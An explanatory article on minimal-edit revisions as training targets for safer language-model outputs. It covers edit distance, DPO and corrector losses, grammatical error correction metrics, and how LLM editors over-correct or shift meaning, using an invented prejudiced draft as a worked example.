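# Minimal-edit revision as a training target for safer model outputs

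## What is a minimal-edit revision, and how is a model trained on one?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast body of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers, partly to make it useful and partly to steer it away from abusive, prejudiced or dangerous answers. The model's own mistakes are a convenient source of these examples. A person or another model corrects a flawed answer (the draft), and the developer trains the model on the corrected text (the revision).

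A minimal-edit revision changes only as much of a draft as the correction needs, while a full rewrite answers the same request afresh and need not keep any of the draft's wording. A minimal edit is enough to fix a misspelt word, but it may not be enough to fix a harmful answer, because the edit has to make the text safe and training on many such texts has to make the model safe. A harmless text can still teach a model little, or teach it something the reviser didn't intend.

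### Counting the edits

The usual measure of how much a revision changes is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Its most common form bears the name of the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965. A computer finds it by working through the two texts from the start. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ tokens of the draft and the first $j$ tokens of the revision, then

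$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where the three options delete a token, insert a token, or pair two tokens up. The cost $c$ is 0 if the paired tokens match and 1 if they differ.

Suppose a user asks a model "Why do Norlanders steal so much?" (Norlanders are an invented people), and the draft is "Those Norlander rats steal because it is in their nature". Below are three possible revisions, with each word counted as one token and capitals and punctuation ignored.

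| Revision | Distance from the draft | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Those Norlander people steal because it is in their nature | 1 | That Norlanders steal, and that they are born to it |
| Those Norlander people steal because they are poor | 6 | That Norlanders steal |
| Nothing shows that Norlanders steal more than anyone else | 10 | None of the draft's claims |

The one-word edit removes the insult but keeps the prejudice. The poverty revision replaces "rats" with "people" and uses three substitutions and two deletions to turn "it is in their nature" into "they are poor". It drops the idea of inborn criminality but still accepts the question's premise, and it adds an explanation that nobody has checked. Only the last revision, the denial, disputes the premise. Its distance of 10 is the largest possible between a ten-word text and a nine-word one. Both texts contain "steal",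 but the word comes one place later in the denial, and aligning the two occurrences adds as many edits as it saves. By this measure the denial is a full rewrite, at the same distance as the refusal "I can't help with that" or an empty response.

### The smallest safe change

Minimal-edit revision is at bottom a constrained optimisation problem. Of all the texts that are safe enough, the reviser looks for the one nearest to the draft:

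$$y^{*}=\arg\min_{y'}\; d(y,y')\quad\text{subject to}\quad u(x,y')\le\tau$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the draft, $y'$ is a candidate revision and $d$ is the distance between the two texts. The function $u$ is a judge's score for how harmful $y'$ is as an answer to $x$, and $\tau$ is the highest score the developer will accept. If the draft already scores $\tau$ or lower, the solution is the draft itself.

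Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, set up a problem of this kind for prompts to image generators. Their system leaves a prompt alone if its expected risk is at most $\tau$ and otherwise looks for a nearby prompt that meets the threshold. An exact search is out of reach, since the risk of a prompt is an average over all the images it might produce. So a language model proposes a limited set of rewrites, and the system picks the one with the lowest value of

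$$J(y')=d(y,y')+\alpha\,\max\{0,\;\hat u(y')-\tau\}$$

where $\hat u$ is an estimate of the risk and $\alpha$ sets the price of exceeding the threshold. A second model then checks the finished image against the same $\tau$, and after a fixed number of failures the system returns its last attempt anyway.

When a penalty replaces the hard limit, the same draft can get a different revision depending on the penalty's weight, $\alpha$. In the Norlander case, suppose a judge gives the one-word edit a risk of 0.8, the poverty revision 0.3 and the denial 0, with $\tau=0.1$ (the scores are invented). At $\alpha=5$ the one-word edit has the lowest total, 4.5, against 7 for the poverty revision and 10 for the denial. The poverty revision has the lowest total at $\alpha=15$, and the denial has the lowest at $\alpha=30$.

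The judge matters at least as much as how the size of an edit is measured. A list of forbidden words accepts the one-word edit. A judge that also rejects claims about a people's inborn character rules that edit out, so the poverty revision becomes the nearest acceptable candidate. A judge that rejects any revision that accepts the premise leaves only the denial. "As little as possible" can therefore mean one word, six or ten, depending on what counts as safe. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* that lists of risks depend on the cultural, regulatory and geopolitical setting of the people a system serves. In practice the judge is often another model, such as Granite Guardian, which Campbell, Abbas and colleagues use to label what is harmful.

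The choice of distance measure isn't neutral either. "No Norlander people steal because it is in their nature" is two substitutions from the draft and denies its explanation. "It is in their nature, so those Norlander rats steal" keeps every claim and the insult, but is at distance 10, as far away as the denial. Counting words can therefore understate or overstate how much the claims change. Lee and Kang's group instead measures meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts point in similar directions. The distance is the angle between them. Dras's *Reluctant Paraphrase*, an early treatment of minimal text change as an optimisation problem, comes closer to counting claims. One part of his measure is how far a change widens or narrows the set of possible situations in which the sentence is true. Another is how the change repackages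 the information, which he gauges by counting the questions the sentence could answer.

Character edits and shared tokens can rank the same pairs differently. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of making pairs of better and worse answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pairs written by other models were slightly closer in character edits than pairs sampled from Llama itself (1,203 against 1,258 on average), but they shared far fewer tokens (18% against 39%). The pairs in which GPT-4-turbo minimally revised Llama's own answer were the closest on both measures, at 1,108 edits and 43%. Even so, these revisions took more than two thirds as many edits as GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers to the same prompts, which differed from Llama's by 1,607. GPT-4-turbo had been told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement,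 a broad instruction that leaves room for many changes.

### A person's text and a model's draft

When a text belongs to a person, the reason to change it as little as possible is fairly simple. Dras assumes an ideal document that says exactly what its author wants and has to change only because of an outside demand, such as a page limit. Every alteration is then a loss, so the editor should make as few as the demand allows. He contrasts this with "remedial" paraphrase, which starts from an imperfect text and aims to fix it.

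Language models have difficulty keeping their edits to human writing minimal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports in its abstract that models significantly altered the meaning of people's essays even when told to make only grammar edits. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that asking a model to preserve the author's voice made its changes to personal narratives smaller but mostly left the direction of those changes the same.

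A model's own harmful draft is a remedial case. The reviser has no author's meaning to preserve, and in the Norlander draft the meaning is most of what is wrong. The reviser's obligations are to the user who asked the question and to the people the answer is about. Staying close to the draft may even be a handicap, because edited text keeps traits of the original. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to match their own style. The edited drafts moved towards that style but remained closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. That experiment concerned style, and it doesn't show whether prejudice in a draft persists in the same way.

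Some requests produce a draft that is partly the user's work and partly the model's. If a user asks a model to polish a speech and the polished version contains a slur, the model wrote that version, but much of the content is the user's, so there is again reason to change as little as possible.

There are practical reasons to stay close to an ordinary model draft. The draft may contain sound information worth saving, a small difference may show the model where it went wrong, and text that resembles the model's own may be easier for it to learn from. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives this last reason for revising a model's answers instead of training it on answers from elsewhere. It argues that human-approved answers can be so unlike the model's own that imitating them shifts its behaviour more than intended. More recent work on fine-tuning makes a similar case. *MixSD*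 (2026) hypothesises that a model can learn tokens it already considers likely with very little change to its parameters, while learning unlikely tokens disrupts its existing abilities. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) found that a model forgot less of its earlier skills when a rewriting model first adapted the training answers to its usual style.

These results favour text the model would plausibly have written, but such text doesn't have to keep the words of a particular draft. A full rewrite by the same model could also qualify.

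### Four ways to train on a revision

The simplest use of a revision is as a target for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers word by word. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y'_t\mid x,\,y'_{<t})\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\mathcal D$ is the collection of requests $x$ with their revisions $y'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y'_t\mid x,y'_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the revision's $t$-th token, given the request and the revision's earlier tokens. The formula does not include the draft. If the target is the one-word edit, nine of its ten words come from the draft, and the loss weights "nature" and "people" equally.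 Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts, uses revisions as SFT targets in its first stage.

A developer can instead keep the draft and make a preference pair, with the revision as the better answer and the draft as the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced what has become a standard way to train on such pairs. The DPO loss is

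$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta(a)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training, so $\Delta(a)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less likely an answer $a$ has become since the start. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$ and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

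The loss depends only on the difference between the winner's $\Delta$ and the loser's. With $\beta=0.1$, if $\Delta$ is 2 for the winner and −3 for the loser, the difference is 5 and the loss is about 0.47. If $\Delta$ is −1 for the winner and −6 for the loser, the difference and the loss are the same, but the model is now less likely to give the good answer than it was before training. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement, and *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) notes that it arises particularly when the two answers differ in only a few tokens.

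The draft and the one-word edit both open with "Those Norlander", so the probability of those words cancels out of the difference. The probabilities of the words after the change do not cancel, because the model predicts "steal because it is in their nature" after "people" in one answer and after "rats" in the other.

The revision can also train a different model altogether. A corrector reads a request and a draft and writes a better answer, and the model that wrote the draft stays as it was. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained theirs with the loss

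$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrector}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\big]$$

in which $\mu_\phi$ is the corrector with parameters $\phi$, $y_o$ the original answer and $y_c$ the corrected one. This is SFT with the draft added to the input, and the addition changes what the unaltered words can teach: the corrector can learn to copy them from the draft, where an SFT model has to learn to produce them unprompted. Ji and colleagues encouraged copying by first training the corrector to return some answers unchanged. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections under principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and they left alone any answer that already met them. Correctors do not depend on edits, however. Campbell and colleagues built their training data by pairing unsafe answers with safe answers to the same prompt from existing datasets, so their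 "corrections" never started from the drafts they replace.

The remaining use treats the revision as a guide to which tokens deserve reward or penalty. Guo and colleagues had ChatGPT change a model's weak answers as little as possible, with a good answer as reference, and then ran the edit-distance calculation to find the altered tokens. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\tilde r_t\,\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid\tilde y_{<t},x)\;+\;\sum_{t}\hat r_t\,\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid\hat y_{<t},x)$$

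with $\tilde y$ the revision and $\hat y$ the draft. The weight $\tilde r_t$ is a positive number $\alpha$ (unrelated to the price above) for tokens that the reviser added or substituted, and a number $\gamma$, which may be zero, for the rest. The weight $\hat r_t$ is a positive number $\beta$ for tokens that the reviser deleted or replaced, and zero for everything the reviser kept. Applied to the one-word edit, this rewards "people", penalises "rats" and puts no penalty at all on "it is in their nature". The poverty revision extends the penalty to those five words. With the denial, the comparison marks nearly the whole draft as bad and no longer singles anything out.

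This use relies most heavily on edits being small. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the altered tokens extra weight in the DPO loss, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, trained a separate model to repair wrong solutions with few edits, and used the probability that model gave each original token as a sign of whether the token was at fault. Both groups tested their methods on tasks such as question answering and mathematics, where a reference answer usually establishes what the error was. Dutulescu and colleagues look for the tokens at fault without editing the pairs. They estimate whether penalising each token in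 the losing answer would also damage the winning answer, based on the direction in which that token would push the model's parameters.

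## What has grammatical error correction learned about keeping edits small?

Grammatical error correction is the task of correcting faulty sentences, usually written by language learners. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of a sentence a correction may change. Their experiments show how to make a language model edit sparingly, and which errors it then stops fixing.

Grammatical error correction has two standards. A minimal edit only makes a sentence grammatical, while a fluency edit also makes it sound natural to a native speaker. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) illustrates the difference with a learner's sentence, "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". The minimal edit is "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", which is still awkward. The fluency edit is "They just create such a good impression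 that people are compelled to buy it". The minimal edit makes four word-level changes to the original, and the fluency edit makes six.

### Scoring a correction edit by edit

The usual scoring rules come from competitions. In the CoNLL-2014 shared task, 13 teams entered systems that corrected the same 50 essays by students at the National University of Singapore. Two native speakers independently marked the errors, sorted them into 28 types and supplied a correction for each (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014, *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*).

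One of their examples begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The annotator makes three edits: "a doubt" becomes "doubt", "system" becomes "systems" and "has" becomes "have". A system that makes only the first edit has a precision of 1, because its only edit is correct, and a recall of 1/3, because it made one of the three needed edits.

To count edits, a scorer must split the difference between two sentences into separate changes, and it can often do this in more than one way. For example, deleting "a" from "a doubt" gives the same result as replacing "a doubt" with "doubt", but a scorer that compares edits literally treats them as different. The official scorer, MaxMatch (M²), searches for the split that best matches the annotator's.

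M² relies on people to mark the edits in the reference corrections. Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017), in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*, automated that step with a toolkit called ERRANT. ERRANT aligns an original sentence with its correction, extracts the edits and uses rules to assign each a type. They count five edits between "He only can look at the TV in the night" and "He can only watch TV at night": a change of word order, a new verb, a new preposition and two deleted determiners. Experts rated the automatic edits good or acceptable in at least 95% of cases.

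The F-score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2P+R}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,c}{(1+\beta^2)\,c+\beta^2m+w}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct edits, $m$ the number of needed edits the system missed, and $w$ the number of wrong edits it made. The organisers used $\beta=1$, which weights precision and recall equally, in 2013 and switched to $\beta=0.5$ for 2014. They reasoned that users accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are highly accurate, and that missing an error is less bad than proposing a wrong correction.

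Ng and colleagues describe F0.5 as emphasising precision twice as much as recall, but the ratio is steeper for individual mistakes. For a given number of correct edits, one wrong edit lowers F0.5 as much as four missed ones. F2 ($\beta=2$) reverses this ratio. The system that only deleted "a" left two of the three errors in the sentence, yet it scores 0.71 on F0.5. It would score 0.38 on F2.

Suppose a text needs 10 edits. System A makes 6, of which 5 are correct, and System B makes 16, of which 8 are correct.

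| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

With equal weights, systems A and B score almost the same. Researchers worried about needless changes would choose A by a wide margin, and those worried about missed harm would choose B by nearly as much, even though the systems and their output are the same in both cases.

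The choice of metric also changes the ranking of the real entries from 2014. The Nara Institute of Science and Technology's system came ninth on F0.5, with a precision of 21.57% and a recall of 29.38%. Only the winner, from the University of Cambridge, had a higher recall (30.10%). If we compute F2 from the same figures, the Nara system comes second. However, F0.5 doesn't reward a system for making very few edits. The University of Franche-Comté's system had by far the highest precision, 70%, but it edited so little that its recall was 1.72%, and it finished eleventh.

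### The case for fluency

In 2016 Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues argued in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* that the field was measuring the wrong thing. Annotators who must give every error a code look for errors that fit a code, such as a wrong tense, and pass over phrasing that is merely unnatural. The coded correction of "social media has shorten our distance" is "shortened our distance", but a native speaker would write "shortened the distance between us".

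To test which kind of correction people prefer, they collected new corrections of the CoNLL-2014 sentences from three experts, all authors of the paper, and 14 crowd workers. People made about two changes per sentence when told to make only the fewest needed for it to be grammatical. When told to make whatever changes would make the sentence read like a native speaker's, the experts made about four and the crowd workers about seven.

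Crowd workers ranked different versions of 300 sentences by grammaticality and preservation of meaning, and Sakaguchi and colleagues converted the rankings into scores. Fluency edits scored 1.16 when made by experts and 0.98 when made by crowd workers, a statistical tie. Minimal edits scored 0.27 and −0.02 respectively, and the uncorrected sentences scored −2.93. The raters preferred fluency edits, but minimal edits achieved roughly three quarters of the same improvement over the uncorrected sentences.

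Freedom to rewrite also made the corrections less predictable. Two experts produced the same minimal edit for 38.7% of sentences and the same fluency edit for 15.3%. Half of the sentences on which they agreed were sentences both had left unchanged. Low agreement matters for automatic scoring because a system may write a good sentence that no annotator wrote. Sakaguchi and colleagues still recommended fluency edits as references. They reported results with GLEU, a score that compares overlapping runs of words instead of coded edits. With experts' fluency edits as references, GLEU had a rank correlation of 0.82 with expert judgements of the 2014 systems. With experts' minimal edits the correlation was 0.79, a small difference when there are only 12 systems to rank.

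One criticism of M² is that it treats the deletion of a long phrase as a single edit. A system can therefore delete a lot of text and still appear to have made few changes.

JFLEG, the dataset that Napoles and colleagues released the next year, applied the fluency standard. It has 1,511 sentences written by learners, with four corrections each, and the corrections differ from the originals by 13 characters on average, against 3 to 6 in earlier datasets. Yet Napoles and colleagues told annotators that their edits "must be conservative" and that they should keep as much of the original as possible. JFLEG therefore keeps the aim of changing little but raises the standard for the finished sentence. In the optimisation problem set out earlier, the dispute it addresses is mostly about the constraint $u(x,y')\le\tau$, with sounding natural in place of being safe, and much less about the distance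 $d$.

The conservative instruction seems to have left some sentences awkward. In a sample of 100 sentences, annotators made a fluency edit to fewer than half of the awkward ones, and 23% of the corrected sentences were still awkward. Napoles and colleagues suggest that the low rate of fluency edits may explain the remaining awkwardness.

The new standard also changed which systems ranked highest. Of four leading systems, one from Adam Mickiewicz University that was tuned to M² had the highest M² score on the minimally edited CoNLL-2014 sentences, 49.5, but the lowest on JFLEG. A neural translation system from Cambridge came third on CoNLL-2014 with 39.9 and first in the human ranking on JFLEG. It also changed the meaning of 15 sentences in the sample of 100. For example, it turned "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly" into "First, please let me buy something bad". Because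 the new sentence is fluent, a judge who saw only the output would not notice that the meaning had changed.

All this evidence is about readers, and none of these experiments asked learners which correction of their own sentence they would prefer. Ng and colleagues assume that users will reject an inaccurate checker, while Sakaguchi and colleagues assume that learners ultimately want to sound fluent. Both assumptions are plausible. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found shifts of meaning in essays edited only for grammar, which is a reason not to treat readers' preferences as a guide to what writers want.

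### Why language models over-correct

Older neural systems tended to change too little, so their developers discarded training examples that needed no correction. Large language models instead over-correct, changing parts of the text that were not wrong. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) attribute this to how the models are trained. Next-token prediction favours likely wording, and training on instructions gives a model more freedom in phrasing, so the model tends to make text more fluent even where the original was acceptable. They do not test this explanation separately.

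Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) give an example of over-correction in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*. In one sentence, Llama-3.1-8B correctly changed "start" to "starts", but it also changed "can not" to "can't", put "travelling" into American spelling, added an article before "beach" and added irrelevant text after the end of the sentence.

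Much newer models still overcorrect. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, a plain instruction to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. They tested the models on the development set of BEA-2019, a standard benchmark for minimal edits. Recall was high, but precision was often below 45%, so more than half of the edits did not match the reference in those cases.

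Not all of those unmatched edits were model mistakes. While preparing training data, Staruch and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to repair only the spacing in sentences that people had already corrected. The model over-corrected 6% to 8% of the sentences by making other changes. When the researchers checked the BEA-2019 development set by hand, however, they judged that 81% of the changed sentences had needed the change. The human correctors had missed errors such as "partyies" and a doubled "and". The researchers estimate that at least 5% of the references in that set are wrong, and fixing such an error lowers a model's precision score.

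False alarms also arise because the references record only a few of the possible good corrections. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues argue that scores therefore underestimate correction systems. They built an automatic judge that decides whether an edit is valid based on its grammaticality, faithfulness and fluency, without requiring it to match a reference. One version, which puts a series of questions to language models, agreed with human annotators 90% of the time.

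### What makes them edit less

The simplest remedy is to show the model more sentences that need no correction. Staruch and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on faulty sentences alone. It scored 60.74 out of 100 for precision and 58.79 for recall on the BEA-2019 development set. When they restored the correct sentences that the training data had originally contained, precision rose to 68.99 and recall fell to 57.12. They then also used each corrected sentence as an input that the model should return unchanged. For example, "Alice have a cat" should become "Alice has a cat", which should itself stay as it is. This raised precision to 71.42 and lowered recall to 53.42.

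They got their best results by ordering the training data. In the last stage of training, the model saw only faulty sentences and then only correct ones, so that it learned to make corrections before it learned to leave correct sentences unchanged. The learning rate in the final step, which sets how far each example moves the model's parameters, controls how cautious the model becomes. Raising that rate from 1 to 5 ten-millionths increased precision from 65.90 to 79.74 but cut recall from 58.18 to 24.79. With a rate in between, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 reached an F0.5 score of 78.70 on the BEA-2019 test set, then a record for a single model. Its recall was 67.03, so it missed about a third of the needed edits.

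Preference training is another approach. Edit-wise preference optimisation, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the reward to individual edits instead of the whole sentence. Staruch and colleagues list its score with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as 75.91 on BEA-2019 and 70.26 on CoNLL-2014. Their own 27-billion-parameter model scored lower on CoNLL-2014, at 68.89, so neither method is better on both benchmarks. In *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, Li and Wan (2026) trained a reward model that gives edited tokens more weight than the rest of the sentence. Its rewards worked significantly better than rewards from fixed rules.

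Goto and colleagues avoid training. They sample eight corrections of a sentence from one model, break each into edits with ERRANT or a similar tool, and apply only the edits that appear in a threshold number of samples. The idea is that a grammatical error can be fixed in few ways, so the samples contain the same edit, while optional rewording varies from sample to sample. Precision did rise with the number of samples that shared an edit. In the sentence about the semester, a threshold of seven samples out of eight left only the change from "start" to "starts".

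The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on BEA-2019 from 56.3 to 68.7. Its effect was largest on CWEB-G, a benchmark with few errors, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 22.9 to 36.9. It did little for a model already trained with edit-wise preferences, which moved from 73.3 to 74.6 on BEA-2019 and from 43.6 to 43.4 on CWEB-G. It also did not help much on text that needed extensive correction, and Qwen3-8B fell from 55.5 to 48.7 on Falko-Merlin, a German dataset with nearly three word changes per sentence.

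Karpo and Chernodub also changed only the instruction, not the model's parameters. Telling a model to make minimal edits doesn't define what counts as an error, so they added ERRANT's list of 25 error types and prohibited any change that didn't belong to one. The list helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro but made the other commercial models slightly worse.

Their second finding came by accident, when they put several unrelated sentences into one request to save time and money and the models began to edit less. As the number of sentences per request rose from 1 to 120, the share left unchanged rose from 33.8% to 50.5% for Gemini 3.1-Pro and from 43.8% to 80.7% for Qwen3-8B. Precision rose, but recall fell, and so did a separate measure of fluency, because the models left more clumsy phrasing in place. Karpo and Chernodub conjecture that a longer input spreads the model's attention thinner,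 so that it catches only the clearest errors, but they did not examine the models' internals.

Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.32 on BEA-2019, within 0.4 points of the fine-tuned record, with 15 sentences per request and a further round of automated prompt revision. The revised prompt replaced the list of 25 error types with a plain description of what to fix and what to leave alone. At least on learners' essays, careful prompting can now do almost as well as fine-tuning.

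Most of these gains are in F0.5, and they look different under a score that penalises missed errors more heavily, such as F2, which readers can calculate from the published precision and recall.

| Remedy | Model and test | F0.5 before and after | F2 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding correct sentences, in the best training order | Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 development set | 60.3 → 67.2 | 59.2 → 53.5 |
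| Voting on edits | Llama-3.1-8B, CWEB-G | 22.9 → 36.9 | 43.3 → 34.0 |
| Instruction to edit minimally | Claude Opus 4.6, BEA-2019 development set | 56.2 → 55.8 | 52.3 → 34.6 |

In the last row, F0.5 hardly changes, although the model misses two fifths of the correct edits it used to make. Precision and recall can improve together. Both rose by nearly two points when Karpo and Chernodub revised the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a developer who chose one of the remedies in the table for its F0.5 would unknowingly choose a corrector that misses more errors.

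### Grammatical errors and harms

Some of this should carry over to correcting harmful drafts. Any corrector has to recognise text that needs no correction, which it learns from examples of unchanged text. Ji and colleagues did much the same for safety when they first trained their corrector to return some answers unchanged. The steep fall in recall in Staruch and colleagues' experiment suggests caution about how many such examples to use, since a safety corrector that leaves too much text alone would let harmful answers through.

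The comparison is weaker for faults that can't be traced to particular words. Most grammatical errors involve only a word or two, and Napoles and colleagues define a minimal edit as a change to one or two tokens. One correction can require another, as when changing "social network plays" to "social networks" also requires changing "plays" to "play", but small edits still fix both errors. In the Norlander draft, a small edit can fix the word "rats", but the assumption that Norlanders steal isn't contained in any single word.

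Annotators disagree about what to correct even in grammar. The two CoNLL-2014 annotators reached a kappa of 0.43 on which words needed correcting, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One marked 2,397 errors and the other 3,331. When Ng and colleagues scored each annotator's edits against the other's, as they would a system's, the F0.5 scores were only 45.36 and 38.54. Both annotators were correcting the same essays to a shared standard of written English, which revisers of harmful text may not have, as Campbell and colleagues' remark about cultural and political settings implies.

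Edit scores also give partial credit. This suits grammar, because correcting nine of an essay's ten errors improves it. It suits safety less well, because an answer with nine of its ten slurs removed still contains a slur, and an answer that explains how to make a poison may be just as dangerous after losing nine sentences if the tenth has the recipe. The F-score also counts every edit equally, so missing a comma lowers the score as much as missing a threat.

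Voting works well for grammar but could fail on harm. Goto and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content the model adds while correcting could survive the vote if many samples contained it. They expect this to be rare, since samples seldom repeat the same harmful wording, but they have not tested it. Harm that is already in the draft is harder to remove by vote. Suppose a model produces eight revisions of the Norlander draft. All eight replace "rats" with "people", and six also deny that Norlanders steal, each in different words. The substitution gets eight votes and each form of the denial gets one, so the vote keeps only the one-word edit and leaves the prejudice intact, even though most of the revisions contradicted it.

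## What is lost when a correction changes more than it needs to?

Each unnecessary change may alter what the author meant or replace a correct statement with a wrong one, and it gives whoever checks the correction more to read. The evidence for these problems comes mostly from people's writing, business documents and computer code, where most of the original is worth keeping.

### Changes to the author's meaning

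In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues compared how people and models revise the same essays. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, university students wrote 86 essays about self-driving cars. Each student received feedback from an expert and wrote a second draft. The researchers later gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked the models for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion of the essay from its first paragraph, or an expansion.

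The researchers used embeddings to measure how far, and in what direction, the meaning of each essay had moved. They also calculated a divergence score from word frequencies and counted parts of speech and words associated with emotions.

The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions on the embedding map, while the models' revisions moved them further, in a shared direction, into a region that contained no student essays. When students revised their own work, the frequency of most parts of speech and emotion words changed by less than 5%. Under the "minimal" instruction, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Their average divergence scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the students. In general revisions, the models also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones.

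However, the "minimal" instruction, as given in the appendix, was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which does not ask for a minimal edit. Claude Haiku replaced more of the students' vocabulary under this instruction than when told simply to revise the essay (0.57 against 0.48). The figures therefore describe rewriting at a roughly constant length, and are weak evidence of what a model does when asked to change as little as possible.

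The grammar instruction is a better test. Without the expert's feedback, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.05 on the embedding map, compared with 0.24 for its "minimal" rewrites. For Gemini, the figures were 0.04 and 0.35. On a second set of embeddings, adding the feedback roughly tripled the movement caused by grammar edits. This is unsurprising, since the feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording. The abstract's finding that models alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits refers to the runs with feedback.

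Some essays still changed in ways that grammar correction doesn't require. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense. Another student concluded that the cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and left that sentence unchanged in the second draft. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" edit softened this to say that the cars "present serious trade-offs".

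Students also changed their arguments when they revised. One student weighed both sides of self-driving cars in the first draft, then argued firmly against them in the second, adding a new argument about lost jobs. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" version stayed close to the original position. A big change is a loss only if the writer didn't want it, and measuring the distance between versions doesn't show whether they did.

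The experiment covers a single topic, so the direction the models shared may partly reflect how they write about self-driving cars. The models were also small, cheap versions that newer ones have replaced. Models also don't always change more than people do. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, a 2025 paper on correcting factual errors in summaries, model editors altered less of the wording than human editors did.

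Writers may not object when their meaning changes. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a model. Heavy users of the model were 69% more likely to produce a neutral essay than people who had no model. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had no model.

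### Correct information and reviewable edits

Rewriting can also damage parts of a text that nobody asked the model to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. Every task had an inverse, so a perfect editor would recover the original document after doing both. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them again. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost 3% to 6% of the content after one such round trip and 25% on average after ten.

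Reorganising a ledger is harder than correcting a sentence in it, so these rates are probably too high for ordinary corrections. But the errors were severe, and easy to miss because they were few. If a system changes only the faulty passage and copies the rest exactly, it can't introduce errors of this kind elsewhere.

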